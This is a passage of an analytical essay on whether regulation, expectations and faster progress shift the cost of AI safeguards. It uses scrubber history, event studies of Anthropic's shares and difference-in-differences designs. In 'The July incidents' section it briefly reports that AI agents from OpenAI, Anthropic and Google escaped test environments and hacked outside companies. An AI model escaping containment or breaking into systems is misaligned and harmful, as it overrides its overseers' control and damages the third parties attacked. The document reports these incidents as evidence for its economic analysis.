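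The form of a rule can affect what people invent. Before 1990, most new American coal plants had to use scrubbers to remove 90 percent of the sulphur from their exhaust gas. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because plants gained nothing by exceeding 90 percent. After the 1990 law there were fewer scrubber patents, but the new designs removed more sulphur, and in 1995 plants installed 11 units that removed at least 95 percent. A law that prescribed one AI safeguard might similarly make that safeguard cheaper but no more effective.

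### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991, the Harvard business professor Michael Porter argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules could make companies more competitive. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes three versions of this idea. The weak version is that such rules lead to innovation. The strong version is that this innovation often saves companies more than they spend on compliance. The narrow version is that flexible rules encourage more innovation than rules that prescribe a method. The history of scrubbers gives some support to the narrow version.

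The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney objected to the strong version in 1995. They argued that if innovation more than paid for itself, companies that want to make money wouldn't wait for a regulator to require it. One answer is that managers put off projects that cost money now and pay off later. Another is that rivals copy an invention, so the company that paid for it gets only part of the benefit. Popp estimated that an average scrubber patent saved the whole industry $6 million and required about $1.5 million of research, so the inventing company would have lost money if it had kept less than a quarter of the savings.

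The evidence for the weak version is fairly good. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers and found that environmental rules generally increase environmental innovation. The effect can be small, though. In one study that Ambec and colleagues review, companies that spent 1 percent more on reducing pollution spent only 0.15 percent more on research and didn't obtain significantly more patents.

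The strong version has less support. Paul Lanoie and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries. Where managers thought environmental rules were stricter, companies innovated more, and this innovation improved their business performance, but the rules' direct harm to performance was larger. Some studies of single industries are more favourable. One found higher productivity at oil refineries around Los Angeles, where air pollution rules were unusually strict. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) reviews 103 publications and describes little consensus on how far innovation offsets the cost of rules.

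Expectations shift the AI trade-off if developers who expect a rule find a cheaper way to meet it. This can happen even if the strong version is false and developers would still be better off without the rule.

### Three AI laws

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to follow safety procedures before training, commission yearly outside audits, report safety incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, finding it overly burdensome for developers, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). "Overly burdensome" is a kind of forecast, but testing it would require a cost figure. Because the bill never became law, nobody can observe what complying with it would have cost. Researchers could still check a forecast for one part of the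 bill, such as the audits, if a later law required that part.

SB 1047's successor, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that it applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish their approach to serious risks and report safety incidents. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out many of SB 1047's stricter requirements, including the four described above. Even an accurate forecast of SB 1047's cost would therefore look much too high if compared with the actual cost of SB 53. The same mismatch arose when regulators softened a pollution rule at the last minute and didn't update the cost forecast.

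A full year of actual costs under SB 53 will not be available to compare with forecasts before 2027. Low costs might also mean only that developers were already doing the required work. Anthropic, for example, already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law's cost to Anthropic is only the cost of what it had to add. SB 53 also mainly requires documents and reports, so its cost will be weak evidence of how much capability a developer gives up for safety.

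The European Union's AI Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission estimated the cost of its original proposal in 2021, before lawmakers added these duties, so its estimate can't be used as a forecast of their cost. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* calls the general-purpose model duties the closest existing legislation to SB 53 and advises companies to consider the two laws together. If a developer spends $1 million on a risk assessment that satisfies both, counting the full amount under each law would double the apparent cost, and counting it under only one would show no assessment cost for the other.

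Forecasts for related rules vary widely. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S* used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, prompted to act as compliance officers, to estimate the hours that companies would need to follow new California privacy rules and a federal reporting rule. The chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than the official estimates. Judging which forecasts were more accurate would require data on what companies then spent.

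To test forecasts for AI laws properly, developers or regulators would have to publish:

- a best estimate made before each duty applies, separate from any maximum, that gives the number of models, staff hours, compute and days of delay;
- a description of the safety work that developers already do or plan to do without the law;
- the same quantities a year or two later, with work that serves several laws listed once;
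- results from the same test of protection on both dates;
- the change in cost of a similar safeguard that no law requires.

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year, which would be a convenient time to collect these figures. Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the later study when a rule is adopted, because a thorough study is difficult otherwise.

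### Pollution meters and AI models

The sulphur programme metered each plant's emissions continuously and fined it $2,000 for every ton above its permits. Compliance was nearly 100 percent, so researchers can be confident that cheating doesn't explain the low costs. Nobody can meter the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster. Substitutes, such as counting the successful attacks on a classifier, cover only certain dangers, and a developer can improve a score without making its model safer. A low cost of compliance with an AI law could therefore mean that developers hadn't fully complied, as it did for coke ovens.

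AI safeguards may also need replacing sooner than pollution equipment. A scrubber added to an existing plant can last about 20 years, but a new AI model may be vulnerable to attacks that the old safeguards don't stop. Frequent rebuilding gives developers more chances to use better methods, and some work carries over from one model to the next, as the history of Anthropic's classifiers suggests. But rebuilding also makes the result of the test depend on how long researchers wait before comparing the forecast with actual spending. Suppose a regulator forecasts a one-time cost of $20 million for a safeguard, and developers build it for $8 million. After a year, the forecast looks far too high. If developers then have to rebuild the safeguard at the same cost for each of the next four models, they will have spent $40 million, twice the forecast.

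## Reading share prices after safety announcements

If investors think a safety measure will reduce a company's profits, its share price should fall when they hear about it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares closed up $14.57, or 15.9 percent, at $106.45, according to WPXI. The rise could mean that investors didn't expect the delay to reduce profits, but share prices move every day for many reasons. Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a move came from one piece of news.

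### How an event study works

A researcher first chooses an event window, the period in which the news should have affected the price. It is often the day of the announcement, or that day and the next few. A longer window allows for slow reactions but also picks up the effects of more unrelated news.

The next step is to estimate what the shares would have returned without the news. The researcher takes an earlier period, say the 120 trading days before the event, and fits a line relating the share's daily return to the market's. The line has two numbers: *α*, the share's average return on a day when the market is flat, and *β*, how many percent the share tends to move when the market moves 1 percent. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one:

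*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* · *R*ₘ),

where *R* is the share's return and *R*ₘ the market's. Suppose *α* is 0.05 percent, *β* is 1.2 and the market rises 1 percent. The expected return is 1.25 percent, so if the shares fall 1.75 percent, their abnormal return is −3 percent.

Shares also have good and bad days for no visible reason, so the abnormal return needs a standard error:

*SE* = *s* · √(1 + 1/*T* + (*R*ₘ − *R̄*)²/Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)²).

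Here *s* is the typical gap between actual and expected returns in the earlier period, *T* is the number of days in that period, *R*ᵢ is the market's return on each of those days and *R̄* is the average of those returns. With 120 days, the square root is usually close to 1. If *s* is 1.5 percent, the standard error is also about 1.5 percent, so an abnormal return of −3 percent is two standard errors from zero. Researchers commonly use two standard errors as the threshold because chance alone produces an abnormal return that far from zero on only about one day in twenty.

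### Anthropic's shares on November 30

The market rose that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) gives gains of 0.65 percent for the S&P 500 and 1.45 percent for the Nasdaq Composite, and newsit.gr's *Wall Street* (2026) gives a gain of 2.7 percent for the Philadelphia index of chip companies. Nobody has a reliable *β* for Anthropic, so the table shows its abnormal return for several assumed values of *β*, with *α* set to zero.

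| Market measure | Its rise | Abnormal return if *β* = 1 | If *β* = 2 | If *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 0.65% | 15.2% | 14.6% | 13.9% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.45% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| Philadelphia chip index | 2.7% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 7.8% |

Companies that rent out computing power for AI may be a closer comparison. On November 30, CoreWeave rose about 9 percent and Nebius 6.6 percent. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that both had fallen about 8 percent on November 24, when Anthropic fell 9 percent. Anthropic's abnormal return on November 30 was about 8 percent relative to the average of the two. That estimate could be too low, because the announcement may have raised their share prices too.

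The timing suggests a smaller effect. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported at 8:53 am in New York that Anthropic's shares were already up more than 3 percent in premarket trading. The earliest timestamp on Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) is 9:07. When the market opened at 9:30, the shares were at $96.71, 5.3 percent above Friday's close of $91.88, according to the German article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). So the shares gained only about 2 percentage points between 8:53 and the opening, and two-thirds of the day's rise in dollars came after the opening.

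Those 2 points would be the better estimate if investors reacted within minutes, as they usually do to short, clear news. But Amodei's essay is more than 4,000 words long, and some investors may have needed an hour or more to decide what they thought of it. The essay may also have been online before 8:53, since a news report only shows the latest time it could have appeared.

Part of the news was already public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* had covered the October filing, in which Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anyone who bought the shares in November could have known about the delay, and an event study measures only the reaction to what investors didn't expect. The new information was the delay's length of at least six weeks, the staff moves, the 14-day wait and Amodei's proposals for legislation.

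Several other things could have raised the price on the same day:

- The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close. As Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains, funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. MSCI had announced this on November 19, so traders had time to buy in advance, but the funds' own purchases may still have pushed up the price.
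- An analyst at GF Securities estimated that Anthropic's annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*.
- Over the weekend there were rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Shares in the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike rose 10 and 8 percent on Monday, which is hard to connect with a delay in training.
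- In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could. Workday, which sells personnel software, fell almost 5 percent in early trading and closed down 2.4 percent, and *Workday Aktie* (2026) blames that passage. Investors who thought Claude could replace commercial software had a reason to buy Anthropic that had nothing to do with safety.

The last of these is the hardest for an event study to handle, because two passages of the same essay are published together and no window can separate their effects on the share price. A narrower window can at least exclude the weekend's rumours.

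### A share with seven days of history

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, so November 30 was their seventh trading day. The six earlier closing prices give only five daily returns from which to estimate *α*, *β* and *s*, and the price swung widely over those days. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day. Before the market opened the next morning, Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported them down 6 percent, and Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) reported them down more than 10 percent. They touched $73.85 on November 25, then rose 11 percent on November 27, the last trading day before the announcement.

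That 11 percent rise implies a close of about $82.79 on November 25, so the shares had fallen 15 percent in the four trading days after their first close. Even if they had fallen in four equal steps, the path with the least variation, the standard deviation of the five returns would be about 6.5 percent. Using this as a rough value for *s* gives a standard error of at least 7.1 percent, which puts an abnormal return of 14.4 percent about two standard errors from zero.

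Two standard errors would be enough for a company with a long history. Here we have only five returns from which to estimate two numbers, so the estimate of *s* is very unreliable and the threshold rises to about 3.2 standard errors. Anthropic's shares would have had to rise or fall abnormally by more than 22 percent to pass that threshold.

The delay could hardly have moved the shares that much. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $7.8 billion in six weeks, and the company was worth about $1.23 trillion before the announcement. If the delay wiped out six weeks of revenue and saved no costs, the loss would be about 0.6 percent of the company's value. A lasting loss of customers to rivals might reduce all future profits by 2 or 3 percent, but five days of history is too little to detect either effect. If other news raised the shares by 17 percent and the delay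 lowered them by 1 percent, the chart would look almost the same, so the rise doesn't establish Tech Trenches' conclusion that investors didn't see the six weeks as a cost.

Share prices over the following days do little to show whether buying by index funds had pushed the price up temporarily. If it had, the price should have dropped once the funds finished buying. Instead, the shares closed at $111.78 on December 2, $121.04 on December 3 and $126.00 on December 4, but by then other news could also have affected the price. According to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), the exchange announced late on December 3 that Anthropic would join another major index, and the same evening The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue target by almost 20 percent. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reports that Anthropic rose 4.1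 percent on December 4, while Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD each lost about 8 percent. That gap of about 12 percentage points is nearly as large as Anthropic's abnormal return on November 30.

### What investors might have been thinking

Suppose a better study confirmed that Anthropic's shares rose abnormally on November 30. Investors could have had several reasons to pay more, and the table shows what each would predict for the shares of other companies. (Alphabet is a complicated test of what happens to rivals, since it competes with Anthropic and also owns part of it.)

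| Reason for the rise | Listed rivals | Chipmakers and cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| The delay costs Anthropic little | Little change | Little change |
| Anthropic will face fewer lawsuits or milder rules | Up if the whole industry benefits, down if rivals now look careless | Slightly up if rules become milder |
| Rivals will slow down too | Up, because competition eases | Down, because labs need fewer chips for now |
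| Anthropic has strong unreleased models | Down | Unchanged or up |
| Index funds had to buy | No change | No change |
| Investors regained confidence in AI | Up | Up |

A cheap delay can't by itself explain a large rise in the share price. If investors think a delay will cost the company nothing, the price should stay the same. It should rise only if they had feared something worse, such as a six-month delay, or if they also expect a benefit.

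Two possible benefits are protection from lawsuits over an accident and lighter regulation from lawmakers who trust Anthropic. But in his essay, Amodei asked for stricter rules, including a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before any lab uses a much more capable model to build the next one. An investor who expected the essay to succeed would expect more regulation, though it would also bind Anthropic's rivals.

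That leads to the idea that rivals will slow down. Amodei describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) how other companies become interested in a safety practice once job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of it. If investors expected delays to spread in the same way, they should have sold shares in chipmakers. Yet Broadcom rose 3.8 percent and the memory maker Micron 6.7 percent, according to AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026). This is some evidence against the idea, but the whole sector was recovering from steep losses earlier in November, which could hide a small negative effect.

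Investors could also take a delay as a sign of strength, since a company with better models in reserve can wait more easily. Scripps News reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, so it may well have had better models in reserve. If investors saw the delay this way, Alphabet's shares should have fallen, but they rose 7.35 percent. Alphabet also had good news of its own that day, when the investment bank Jefferies ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best.

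A general recovery in AI shares best fits the pattern across companies. But it would explain all of Anthropic's rise only if the company's *β* were about 6 against the chip index or 11 against the Nasdaq, and few shares are that sensitive. Something specific to Anthropic probably contributed too, and the index purchases, the revenue estimate and the remark about software are each at least as plausible a cause as the delay.

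### Adding more events

The usual remedy for noise in a single event is to average over many events. If the events are independent and equally noisy, the standard error of the average shrinks with the square root of their number, so using four events instead of one halves it. Candidates from 2026 include OpenAI's August 18 announcement that it had paused some training, Amodei's September 12 call for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's September 28 decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

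Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares on those dates, so a researcher would have to use the shares of companies that invest in them or supply them, which dilutes the effect. Suppose OpenAI accounts for a tenth of a partner's value and a pause lowers OpenAI's own value by 5 percent. The partner's shares should then fall by 0.5 percent. If they typically move 2 percent a day for other reasons, it would take about 64 such events for the average fall to reach two standard errors. Studying ten partners on the same day provides less information than studying ten separate events, because AI shares tend to rise and fall together. On November 20, SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 14.5 percent and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC about 6 percent in a worldwide sell-off.

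The events also differ in what investors learned from them. OpenAI's August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so a fall in their partners' shares might reflect fear of lawsuits or further incidents rather than concern about the pause. The November delay is easier to interpret, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. His call for the whole industry to slow down came on Saturday, September 12, so investors couldn't trade on it until Monday, after a weekend of other news. But because it addressed the whole industry, it is a better test than the November 30 delay of whether investors expect labs to buy fewer chips.

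A researcher should therefore fix the list of events, the companies and the predicted direction of each move before looking at any prices. Running the same calculation on days without safety news also helps. If Anthropic's partners have abnormal returns just as large on those days, the returns after safety announcements are weak evidence that the announcements moved prices. Companies also choose when to make announcements, and one that saves unwelcome safety news for days when its shares are likely to rise will make its safety measures seem popular with investors.

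Anthropic may provide a better event if it decides in January to extend the delay. By the middle of that month its shares will have nearly 40 daily returns, which would lower the threshold from 3.2 standard errors to about 2. If the shares also become less volatile, with *s* at 3 percent, an abnormal move of a little over 6 percent would be large enough to detect. Even then, investors might take an extension as a sign that the safety work is going badly, and the fall in price would overstate what they think waiting costs.

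### Profit and the trade-off curve

Even a perfect event study would measure only how much money investors expect to receive. A share price can therefore rise after a safety measure even if the trade-off curve hasn't moved. Suppose the invented lab is worth $100 billion if it avoids an accident and $20 billion if it has one. With an 8 percent chance of an accident, investors should value it at $93.6 billion. The lab then doubles its safety compute, which lowers the chance to 4 percent but also slows its models' improvement, so that it would be worth only $98 billion without an accident. Investors should now value it at about $94.9 billion, or 1.4 percent more, although the lab has only moved along the same curve by giving up some capability for safety.

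The curve can also shift without affecting the share price. If the lab discovered and published a method that halves the chance of an accident for 5 units of compute instead of 10, its rivals would adopt it. Competition might then force the labs to pass all the savings on to customers through lower prices. Every lab would need less compute for the same level of safety, but shareholders would be no richer.

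Share prices also leave out most of the harm to other people. Suppose an accident at the lab would do $500 billion of damage to outsiders, beyond any compensation the lab paid. Lowering the chance of an accident from 8 to 4 percent would then save outsiders $20 billion on average, while the lab's shareholders would gain only $1.3 billion. If the same measure had also slowed the lab enough to cost shareholders $2 billion, its shares would have fallen, even though outsiders would have gained ten times what the slowdown cost shareholders.

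A change in share price can still affect what a lab can do. To raise $10 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 109 million new shares at $91.88 each, or about 94 million at $106.45. If higher prices lasted, it could buy more chips while giving up less of the company. Like investors withholding money, this would change the lab's resources but not its trade-off curve.

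## Did the options change in 2026, or only the choices?

Share prices, spending figures and leaders' statements can at most help date a change in expectations. To test whether that change moved the trade-off curve, a researcher also has to estimate what a safeguard would have cost without the change. This is hard for 2026 because AI models improved so quickly that safeguards might have become cheaper or more expensive regardless of expectations. Economists often handle this kind of problem with difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in things an event affected with changes in similar things it didn't affect.

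### Exposed and unexposed safeguards

Suppose a government announces that all frontier labs will have to use certain safeguards in two years. Those safeguards are exposed to the announcement, because their developers now expect more demand. Others, which nobody expects a law to require, are unexposed. On the day of the announcement, a typical safeguard of either kind takes 10 percent of a lab's compute. Two years later, at the same level of protection, the exposed ones take 4 percent and the unexposed ones 8 percent. If *E* is the cost of the exposed safeguards and *U* that of the unexposed ones, the estimated effect of the announcement is

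(*E*before − *E*after) − (*U*before − *U*after) = (10 − 4) − (10 − 8) = 4 percentage points.

The unexposed safeguards became 2 points cheaper without any expected law. The method assumes that the exposed ones would have too, and attributes the other 4 points of their drop to the announcement. The table shows how that could be wrong.

| What goes wrong | Invented example | True effect |
|---|---|---|
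| The exposed safeguards were already getting cheaper faster | In the two years before the announcement, they fell by 3 points and the others by 1 | 2 points |
| Developers heard about the law early | The same earlier falls, but the extra 2 points came from work in anticipation of the law | 6 points |
| Methods spread | Half of the fall in the unexposed group came from methods developed for the exposed group | 5 points |
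| Researchers switch groups | The unexposed safeguards would have fallen to 7 percent if nobody had left to work on the exposed ones | 3 points |
| Protection differs | The exposed safeguards need 5.5 percent of compute to stop as many attacks as before | 2.5 points |

The first two problems produce identical cost data but need opposite corrections. Researchers can distinguish them only with a record of what developers believed when they began their work.

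Lawmakers may also prefer to require safeguards that they think labs will soon be able to afford. The costs of the safeguards exposed to the law would then have fallen faster than those of other safeguards even without it. Labs also find savings in anything they use heavily, so if the cost of a safeguard falls only after labs have adopted it, practice may explain the fall better than expectations do.

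If the two groups of safeguards start out using different shares of compute, the estimated effect can depend on whether a researcher compares percentage points or proportions. If exposed safeguards fall from 10 to 5 percent of compute and unexposed ones from 4 to 2 percent, both have halved, so comparing proportions shows no effect, but comparing percentage points shows an effect of 3 points. The researcher should choose between the two before seeing the data.

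A fair test also needs more than a few safeguards. Suppose luck in research gives the change in cost a standard deviation of about 3 points across safeguards. With five safeguards in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups is about 1.9 points, so a 4-point difference could still be chance. With ten in each group, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Safeguards that one team develops with the same methods add less evidence, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

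### The July incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios names Hugging Face and Modal Labs as two of the companies. According to KTVU, Anthropic announced on July 30 that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations, and Meta disclosed its own incident on August 5.

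These disclosures look like a useful shock, because they changed many people's minds within about two weeks. They are clearer evidence that beliefs changed than that the danger suddenly did, since models had evidently been dangerous in this way before most people knew. Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after a newspaper's inquiry.

Labs learned from the incidents about danger and also about how much compute it takes to reduce it. Suppose the invented lab spends 20 units of compute on safety and believes that each halving of the accident chance takes 10 units, so it puts the chance at 4 percent. A break-in reveals that a halving takes 20 units. The lab learns that its accident chance has been 8 percent all along, and that getting to 4 percent will take 40 units instead of 20. If it spends the 40 units, its pace drops from 89 to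 77. Only the lab's believed curve has moved, and it is now more accurate, but an outsider who saw safety spending double and progress slow down might conclude that safety had come to require more compute.

Each of the three positions implies a different prediction. If the curve is fixed, labs may spend much more on containing and monitoring agents, but the same protection will take as much compute as it did in July. If only technology moves the curve, the compute needed may change, but only as much as it does for other safeguards that benefit equally from better models. If expectations also move the curve, the compute needed for containment and monitoring should fall further than it does for those other safeguards, because many more labs now expect to need them. Under the two-year limit proposed earlier for such tests, this additional fall should appear by July 2028.

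The labs' actions so far are consistent with all three views. Sam Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, and labs later moved compute and staff to safety, but they could have made these choices on an unchanged trade-off curve. OpenAI's 20 percent overhead for monitoring could serve as a baseline for later comparisons. If the same protection took 8 percent by July 2028, while the overhead of a similar safeguard with no new demand fell from 20 to 16 percent, that would strongly support the expectations view. The July incidents can't have caused the 96.5 percent drop in the compute that Anthropic's weapons classifiers need, because the drop came before them.

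Other events make it hard to choose a starting date. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic's April announcement about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model began a process that led to an executive order in June and a voluntary federal framework in early August. In June, the administration also applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models. Months before July, therefore, anyone developing safeguards against hacking had reason to expect more demand for them. Measuring from July would miss work that began in April. A researcher could measure from March instead, but that would add four months of general progress to the comparison.

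Labs may also publish safeguard costs more often after an incident, which can make progress seem to speed up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* addresses a similar problem with capability scores, where more frequent releases can look like faster progress. One of its methods therefore draws a straight line between successive record scores instead of keeping the last record until a better model appears. Researchers could do the same with safeguard costs.

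### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast labs develop models.

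The accord makes classifiers that block help with biological and chemical weapons a poor comparison group for the July incidents. They would have been the most natural choice, since the incidents concerned hacking. But the accord also covers biosecurity and chemical threats, so the classifiers' developers could expect more demand only ten weeks after the incidents. Safeguards against fraud or the copying of protected text might be a better comparison, as long as no new rule for them is expected.

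The accord is a test of whether a shared promise changes what labs expect of their rivals. If the curve is fixed, a believable promise would make labs more willing to pay for outside audits, because they would lose less ground to rivals, but the audits would take as much work as before. If the curve shifts with expectations, auditors who can count on six large customers would also develop better methods, so the same audit would take less work.

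How much cheaper depends on details the accord leaves open. It doesn't name a common auditor or a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Suppose developing a good audit method costs $12 million and using it costs another $1 million per company. Each of the six companies would pay $3 million if they split the cost of developing one method, but $13 million if each developed its own. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, so they may still agree on a shared method.

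Auditors also have to believe the promise. A firm that would spend $12 million on a method, and earn $18 million from it if the companies keep their word, should go ahead only if it thinks the chance that they will is above two in three. Without penalties for breaking the promise, the firm may well think the chance is lower.

Gan, whose race model predicts that the accord will not slow labs down, also calculates that if only one of three labs cut capability research from 50 to 10 percent of its compute, its rivals would cut theirs only to 46 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 68 percent. If all three cut to 10 percent, the chance would fall to 52 percent. The rivals slow down a little in the first case even though nobody's trade-off has changed, so a general slowdown after one lab's restraint wouldn't show that the trade-off had changed.

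OpenAI and Anthropic each decided to slow down within about two months of the accord, but neither decision is good evidence that the accord changed anyone's expectations. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay on November 30, after Dario Amodei had been calling for a slower pace for more than two months.

Anthropic's statements suggest that it still expected rivals to press ahead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the critic Nathan Calvin's list of complaints, which includes Anthropic's comment after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". According to WPXI, Amodei also called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he had expected his American rivals to wait just as long, Anthropic would have lost little of its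 lead over them. In the same essay he asked for compulsory tests, which he would have had less reason to do if he thought the voluntary promise was enough.

Companies that signed the accord might spend more on audits than those that didn't, even if the accord had no effect, because a company that already planned to hire auditors gives up very little by promising to do so. The non-signers include Microsoft and AMD, whose heads attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A more informative test than comparing the two groups' spending would be to ask managers in both, every few months, what share of their rivals they expect to complete an outside audit that year. If signers' answers rose after September 29 and non-signers' didn't, the accord would probably have changed expectations. Researchers would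 need to measure separately whether audits then became cheaper.

### Progress at twice the old speed

The main alternative to the expectations view is that more capable models shift the trade-off curve by themselves. This effect should have been larger in 2026 than before, because capability grew faster.

METR's report on Anthropic is the best evidence of how much faster progress has become. METR's researchers worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, with access to internal data and staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It also quotes METR's overall judgment that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between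 March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR.

The estimate depends on METR's method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analysis choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released. An outsider who studied only public models would therefore have seen less of the acceleration.

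An analyst can easily mistake faster progress for an effect of expectations. Suppose each year of progress at the old speed reduces the compute a safeguard needs by a fifth. If the safeguard starts at 10 percent of compute, the analyst would expect it to take 8 percent a year later. If progress has doubled in speed, it will take 6.4 percent, and the analyst might attribute the 1.6-point difference to the July incidents. Over METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, the share after a year could be between 7.5 and 5.1 percent. Extrapolating the old trend is therefore a poor way to estimate what would have happened without the incidents. An unexposed group of safeguards is a better comparison, because faster progress should reduce the compute they need too.

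But better models may not help every kind of safety work equally. METR notes that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. AI will probably speed up work on classifiers more than work on detecting hidden aims, because researchers can easily count the attacks that get past a classifier but can't easily check whether a model has hidden aims. If the exposed safeguards are mostly easy to score and the unexposed ones aren't, a difference-in-differences would attribute an effect of better models to expectations. Researchers should match the two groups on how easily they can score progress.

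METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Taken literally, the figures mean that without that help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old speed, instead of about twice. AI can now also change how much capability a developer gives up for safety, depending on which research it speeds up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and the company's much smaller speedup is a good reason not to assume that safeguards improve as fast as their developers feel they are working.

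According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capability and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the company directed AI's help towards safety research or mainly towards capability. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

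Capability began to grow faster in late 2025, well before the July incidents. A safeguard whose cost started to fall sharply around then fits the technology view better than the idea that the incidents changed what developers expected to sell.

### How much safety research needs the best models

Leaders of frontier labs often argue that they need the most capable models to make progress on safety. If that is true, the cost of safety depends heavily on capability, and slowing capability would also slow the search for cheaper safeguards. A 2026 study tested this argument on 521 papers and blog posts about AI safety from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three annual reviews of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how much each item's main result depended on capable models, for the 477 items where it found enough evidence.

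| What the main result needed | All 477 contributions | The 96 most cited per year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones could show the main result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| A frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Frontier models helped fairly often but were rarely necessary, even for influential work. The share that needed one fell from 6.5 percent in 2023 to 1.9 percent in 2025. The benefit varied by subject. All 43 contributions on theory scored in the lowest category in the table, while stronger models helped with 62.5 percent of the work on evaluations and benchmarks.

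The scores are rough. The author checked ten by hand and agreed with the language model on only five. All five disagreements were about whether stronger models had materially helped, and in four of them the language model had given the higher score, so the 32.9 percent is more likely to be too high than too low. The small share that needed a frontier model is more reliable, since it stayed at or below 5 percent when the author rewrote the instructions to favour either side. But the author couldn't include unpublished work inside the labs, where the research most dependent on stronger models probably takes place.

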